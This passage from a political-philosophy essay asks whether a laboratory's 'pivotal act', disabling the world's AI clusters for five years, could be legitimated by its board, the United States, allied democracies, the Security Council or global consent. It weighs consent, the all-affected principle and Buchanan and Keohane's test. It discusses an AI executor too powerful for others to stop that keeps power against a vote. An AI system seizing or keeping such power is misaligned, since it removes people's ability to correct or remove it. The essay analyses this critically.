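Authorization by elected governments is imperfect too. Officials do much of a modern state's work without any vote, and Buchanan and Keohane point out that an international body puts more steps between voters and decisions. A weak democracy may also join such a body only because staying out would harm it too much, as with the World Trade Organization (WTO). Elected governments also answer only to their own voters, as Congress did over Iran.

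### Holdouts

If every state had to agree, any one of them could stop the act. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all would is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. At 95% each, it is about one in 20,000. A government that knew its vote was decisive could also demand enormous concessions in return for it.

Buchanan and Keohane reject unanimity for global institutions because it would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". A dictator could make a valuable institution illegitimate just by refusing to join. Defenders of unanimity usually argue that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states are the majority in most international bodies, and have more to fear from strong states acting outside those bodies.

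This is a good argument against requiring every state's agreement, but as with a strike on Mistral, the host countries' agreement does most to answer the charge. If only the 30 countries with clusters had to agree, and each had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 74%. If each had a 95% chance, it falls to 21%.

Supporters of a pivotal act often say that a holdout has a veto over everyone's survival. That assumes the act is both safe and necessary, which a sceptical government would dispute. If the laboratory's AI is secretly unsafe, the holdout's refusal may save everyone.

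The holdout argument is strongest against a state that hosts a dangerous project and will not stop it, but in that case the danger itself is the reason for acting.

### Defence against a deadly threat

Defence may not need permission. Brinkmann (2024), in *Degrees of Legitimacy*, imagines a morally dubious state that orders a strict but necessary quarantine during a pandemic. People should comply because they already have a duty not to spread a dangerous disease. But the state is only doing what anyone in that situation would have a right to do, and it does not gain a right to rule them by doing so. In Simmons's terms, the quarantine is justified even though the state is not legitimate.

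Stopping a laboratory that was about to kill everyone could be similar. If so, a company's board would have as much right as the Security Council to stop it, and permission would add nothing to that right.

Part of the disagreement is about what "legitimacy" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that some philosophers associate it with the justification of coercive power. In that sense, a justified act of defence might count as legitimate.

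Like Kosoy's rule, the right of defence is much narrower than the act, since most of the clusters threaten nobody. It also lasts only as long as the emergency. An executor may have no time to ask permission before it acts, but it will have plenty of time during the next five years. It could disable the clusters for 30 days and then restore them unless an authorizer voted for longer. If it lost the vote and kept them disabled anyway, it could no longer cite a lack of time as its reason for acting without permission.

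Somebody also has to judge whether the threat is real. Bensinger's firefighters can usually see smoke, but a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one. Two laboratories might each sincerely believe that the other's AI was about to kill everyone. If sincere belief were enough to justify an attack, each would have a right to destroy the other's clusters.

Criminal courts commonly deal with this problem by asking whether a person who claims self-defence had a sincere belief and reasonable grounds for it. A mandate could help whoever carries out a pivotal act meet that test if people with no stake in the laboratory had seen the same evidence and agreed.

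In judging a training run, an authorizer's independence and expertise matter more than how many people it represents. The UN's new scientific panel might be a better judge than the Security Council. The laboratory's own board would probably be the worst judge, especially if its members owned shares in the company.

### The risk that developers already impose

If AI companies already endanger people without their consent, as Torres complains, then inaction also leaves people exposed to a risk they haven't agreed to. Suppose that letting the race continue has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that the pivotal act would lower this to 4%, including the chance that the act goes wrong. Someone who has agreed to neither risk but must bear one of them has less reason to complain about the 4%. So it is not enough to object that the act imposes a risk without consent.

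But the charge of usurpation is about who decides, so the lower risk does not answer it. If two drivers are racing down your street, a neighbour who shoots out their tyres may make you safer, but that does not entitle the neighbour to ban cars from the street for five years. The neighbour might also be wrong about whether the driving or the shooting was more dangerous. In the laboratory's case, the 10% and 4% figures would probably come from its own staff, who had built an extremely powerful AI without the world's consent and then offered to protect the world from others who did the same.

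A much smaller case has the same structure. In 2022 the American startup Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without seeking official approval. It hoped to build a business that would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In January 2023 Mexico's government said it would prohibit such experiments in the country. It did not need other countries' permission, because it was stopping the activity on its own territory.

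The United States and China could do the same to most of the world's leading AI developers. The complaint about risk imposed without consent is therefore strongest against these two governments, which could lawfully stop most of that risk and have chosen not to. The complaint does much less to justify a laboratory in California acting in India.

### A say for everyone affected

People in Kenya have no vote on whether the United States lets its AI companies continue, although the decision could kill them. Under the all-affected principle, they should have some influence, because people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The principle does not require their consent, so other people can outvote them.

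The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends a very broad version in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. He argues that nobody can tell whom a decision affects until they know the outcome, and that the outcome depends on who gets to vote. If Kenyans have no vote on the laboratory's plans, perhaps nobody will propose sharing its medicines with Kenya, and the decision will then seem to have little to do with Kenyans. Goodin avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

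All five authorizers fall short of this standard. Even the Security Council has no member representing India, Nigeria or Brazil in 2026, and few people in the countries that do have seats would get a direct say. The developers also fall short, because their boards make decisions that may affect everyone. But the standard is less demanding of a global majority than consent theory is. If 60% of the world's people voted for the five-year shutdown after a fair debate, the other 40% would still have had a say in the decision.

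It is less clear that everyone's vote should count equally. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss several ways of weighting votes. One would give your vote more weight the more a decision affected you. Another, which they credit to Goodin and Tanasoca, would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions.

A table of population shares doesn't measure how much each person has at stake or how strongly they care. In a vote on the shutdown, everyone's life might be at stake, which is a reason to weight votes equally. But a worker in a Taiwanese chip factory could also lose a job, and a patient could die waiting for a drug that a better AI would have designed. Weighting votes in proportion to stakes would give both of them extra votes. If everyone instead had a fixed number of votes to use across many decisions, the worker and the patient could get extra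 weight by saving theirs for this one, but so could a campaigner who cared more about the issue than anyone whose life it would change.

Even a worldwide vote may be unable to legitimize some acts. In Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011), an ideal democracy could give everyone a vote, but the logic of democracy would still limit what they could decide. One plausible limit is that a majority may not vote away people's power to vote again. Under that limit, a world majority could approve a five-year shutdown, but not an executor too powerful for any later vote to remove.

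### Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane thought a global democracy was unrealistic. No worldwide public regularly debates common problems, and a federation of existing states would include many that were themselves illegitimate. They proposed a less demanding test for bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the Security Council. It has three parts:

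1. Democratic states that respect people's rights should continue to consent to the institution. A few may refuse. A democracy that is fighting an unjust war, for example, cannot make an institution illegitimate by objecting when it tries to stop the war.
2. The institution should not persist in violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and its conduct should broadly match its own procedures and goals.
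3. It should give outsiders enough information to check its record and challenge its aims, and it should be able to change in response.

The laboratory's board has no state's consent, so it does not answer the charge. Authorization by the United States would add the consent of one democracy. Authorization by the nine democracies would add more, but India, Brazil and France are also democracies and have not agreed. Replacing the eight allies with China would leave only one consenting democracy, but it might still increase the benefits, because a shutdown with Chinese cooperation would be less likely to start a war.

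The Security Council has wider membership but a poor record of following its own rules. While the UN had sanctions on Iraq, its Oil-for-Food Programme let Saddam Hussein's government sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for humanitarian goods. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane considered the most damning charge to be that the Council's oversight bodies and the Secretary-General's office had not followed the UN's accountability procedures. They also fault an institution if its decision-making procedures prevent it from achieving its main goals. A Council that could never stop a dangerous project in a permanent member's territory would have this defect.

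All five authorizers would struggle to be open, because sabotage usually depends on secrecy. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer may reasonably assume that something is wrong with it, and outsiders could assume the same about an AI that a laboratory would not let them test. A government might answer that publishing the plan would invite an attack. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, but they think public discussion can correct for it, whereas the public cannot respond to secret action by unaccountable officials.

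Their test has an exception that a defender of the act could use. In extraordinary circumstances, an institution may be legitimate even if it fails one or two of the requirements in the second part. This requires that no alternative institution is feasible, that the situation without the institution would be grim enough, and that the institution has the means and the will to correct its failings. Human extinction is certainly grim enough. But an executor that no other state could stop would have little reason to correct its failings, so the exception would apply only if somebody else could switch off its AI.

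Even an authorizer that passed the whole test might lack the right to approve this particular act. Buchanan and Keohane mostly discuss institutions that make rules and reward or penalise states for how they respond. They say these institutions generally do not wield coercive power. A trade embargo would fit their account well, but sabotage would need a stronger justification.

### Legitimacy by degrees

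Buchanan and Keohane say that the more of the requirements in the second part an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Some philosophers go further and treat legitimacy itself as a matter of degree. On that view, a laboratory with Security Council approval could be more legitimate than one with only American approval, even if neither was fully legitimate. Brinkmann examines several ways of making sense of this idea and finds a problem with each.

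The simplest version measures how many people an institution has a right to rule. As Brinkmann points out, this would make the United States more legitimate than Germany just because it has more people. A better version measures the share of an institution's subjects that it has a right to rule, which is roughly what the population table does. But a government could then raise its score by abandoning people it had treated badly.

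That objection is weaker for a pivotal act. An executor could raise its share of consent by leaving alone the countries that refused permission, and those countries would usually prefer this. Supporters of the act would reply that leaving some clusters running defeats the purpose. They may be right, but that only means a less objectionable act would also be less useful.

Another version counts rights. Brinkmann objects that nobody can say how many rights an institution has. A right to close data centres could be one right, or a separate right for every building on every day of the year. Even with an agreed list, two institutions could be ranked only if one had all of the other's rights and more.

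If each government can authorize the shutdown only on its own territory, the nine democracies rank above the United States alone, because they can authorize everything it can and more. The same is true of the United States and China together. But neither group ranks above the other, because the democracies can consent for Germany, which the second group cannot, and the second group can consent for China. An American president therefore cannot use this version of the degrees view to decide whether to ask the allies or China.

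José Luis Martí, whom Brinkmann quotes, links degrees of legitimacy to what people owe an institution. As an institution gets closer to the ideal, people might acquire duties to accept punishment if they disobey it, not to interfere with it, and to obey it. India might then have a duty not to retaliate against an executor acting for the Security Council, but no duty to help the executor. This would give a partial mandate some practical effect, although somebody would still have to decide how much legitimacy each duty requires.

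A higher rank also does not remove anyone's complaint. If two of a house's three owners let a builder knock it down, the builder is in a better position than if none had agreed, but the third owner has still lost a house without agreeing to it.

### Where the choice of standard decides the answer

The four standards give these results for the five authorizers, and for broad global consent.

| Authorizer | Consent | All-affected principle | Buchanan and Keohane's test | Degrees |
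|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's board | Covers only its own machines | Fails | Fails | Lowest |
| United States | Covers one country | Fails | Fails: one democracy agrees | Above the board |
| Nine democracies | Covers nine countries | Fails | Better, but many democracies have not agreed | Above the United States |
| United States and China | Covers two countries, with most of the clusters | Fails | One democracy agrees, though the benefits may be larger | Above the United States, but hard to compare with the nine |
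| Security Council | Covers nearly every country, if joining the UN was enough | Falls short | Mixed: wide membership, weak accountability | Above the other four, if joining the UN was enough |
| Nearly all states | Covers every country except the holdouts | Passes if people could influence their governments | Passes if the executor is open and others can correct it | Higher still |

The consent column is based on the assumption that governments can consent for their people. Simmons would reject that assumption, so even the last row would fall well short by his standard.

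All four standards reject both the board and the United States acting abroad alone. They also give the executor no right to keep its power indefinitely. On Simmons's account, consent lasts only while the holder keeps to the terms. Under the all-affected principle, people need to be able to vote again. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions that outsiders can challenge and change. Even on the degrees view, an executor that ignored its mandate would lose whatever legitimacy the mandate had given it.

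These standards differ on whom the United States should ask next. Buchanan and Keohane's test gives it a reason to start with the other democracies, while putting the most weight on the consent of the countries that would lose their clusters gives it a reason to start with China. The all-affected principle gives neither the democracies nor China a right to decide for everyone else, though it would favour whichever was more willing to put the plan to a wider vote.

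Whether Security Council authorization answers the charge of usurpation depends on how much states agreed to when they joined the UN, a question that Resolution 1540 raised. If joining gave the Council power over any threat it identified, the charge fails as far as governments are concerned; otherwise it stands. Under the all-affected principle, what states agreed to matters much less, because nearly everyone alive today was born after 1945 and has never voted on the Charter.

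Broad global consent does not remove the disagreement completely. Suppose every UN member except India approves the shutdown. India has about 1.45 billion people, so the approving governments represent roughly 82% of the world's population. Under the consent standard, disabling clusters in India would still usurp a decision that belongs to Indians, unless a particular Indian project was so dangerous that anyone would be entitled to stop it. Under the all-affected principle, Indians would have lost a vote they took part in, much as Texans can be outvoted in a national election. Because India is a democracy, Buchanan and Keohane would count its refusal as a serious objection, but not as a veto.

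Which answer is right depends on whether India and the other countries already form a community that can outvote its members. Texans have shared a government with other Americans for most of the time since 1845. Indians share the UN with the rest of the world, but their government joined an organisation whose General Assembly can't order it to close a data centre. A treaty that let a large majority give such orders would settle the matter for every country that ratified it, including any that later lost a vote.
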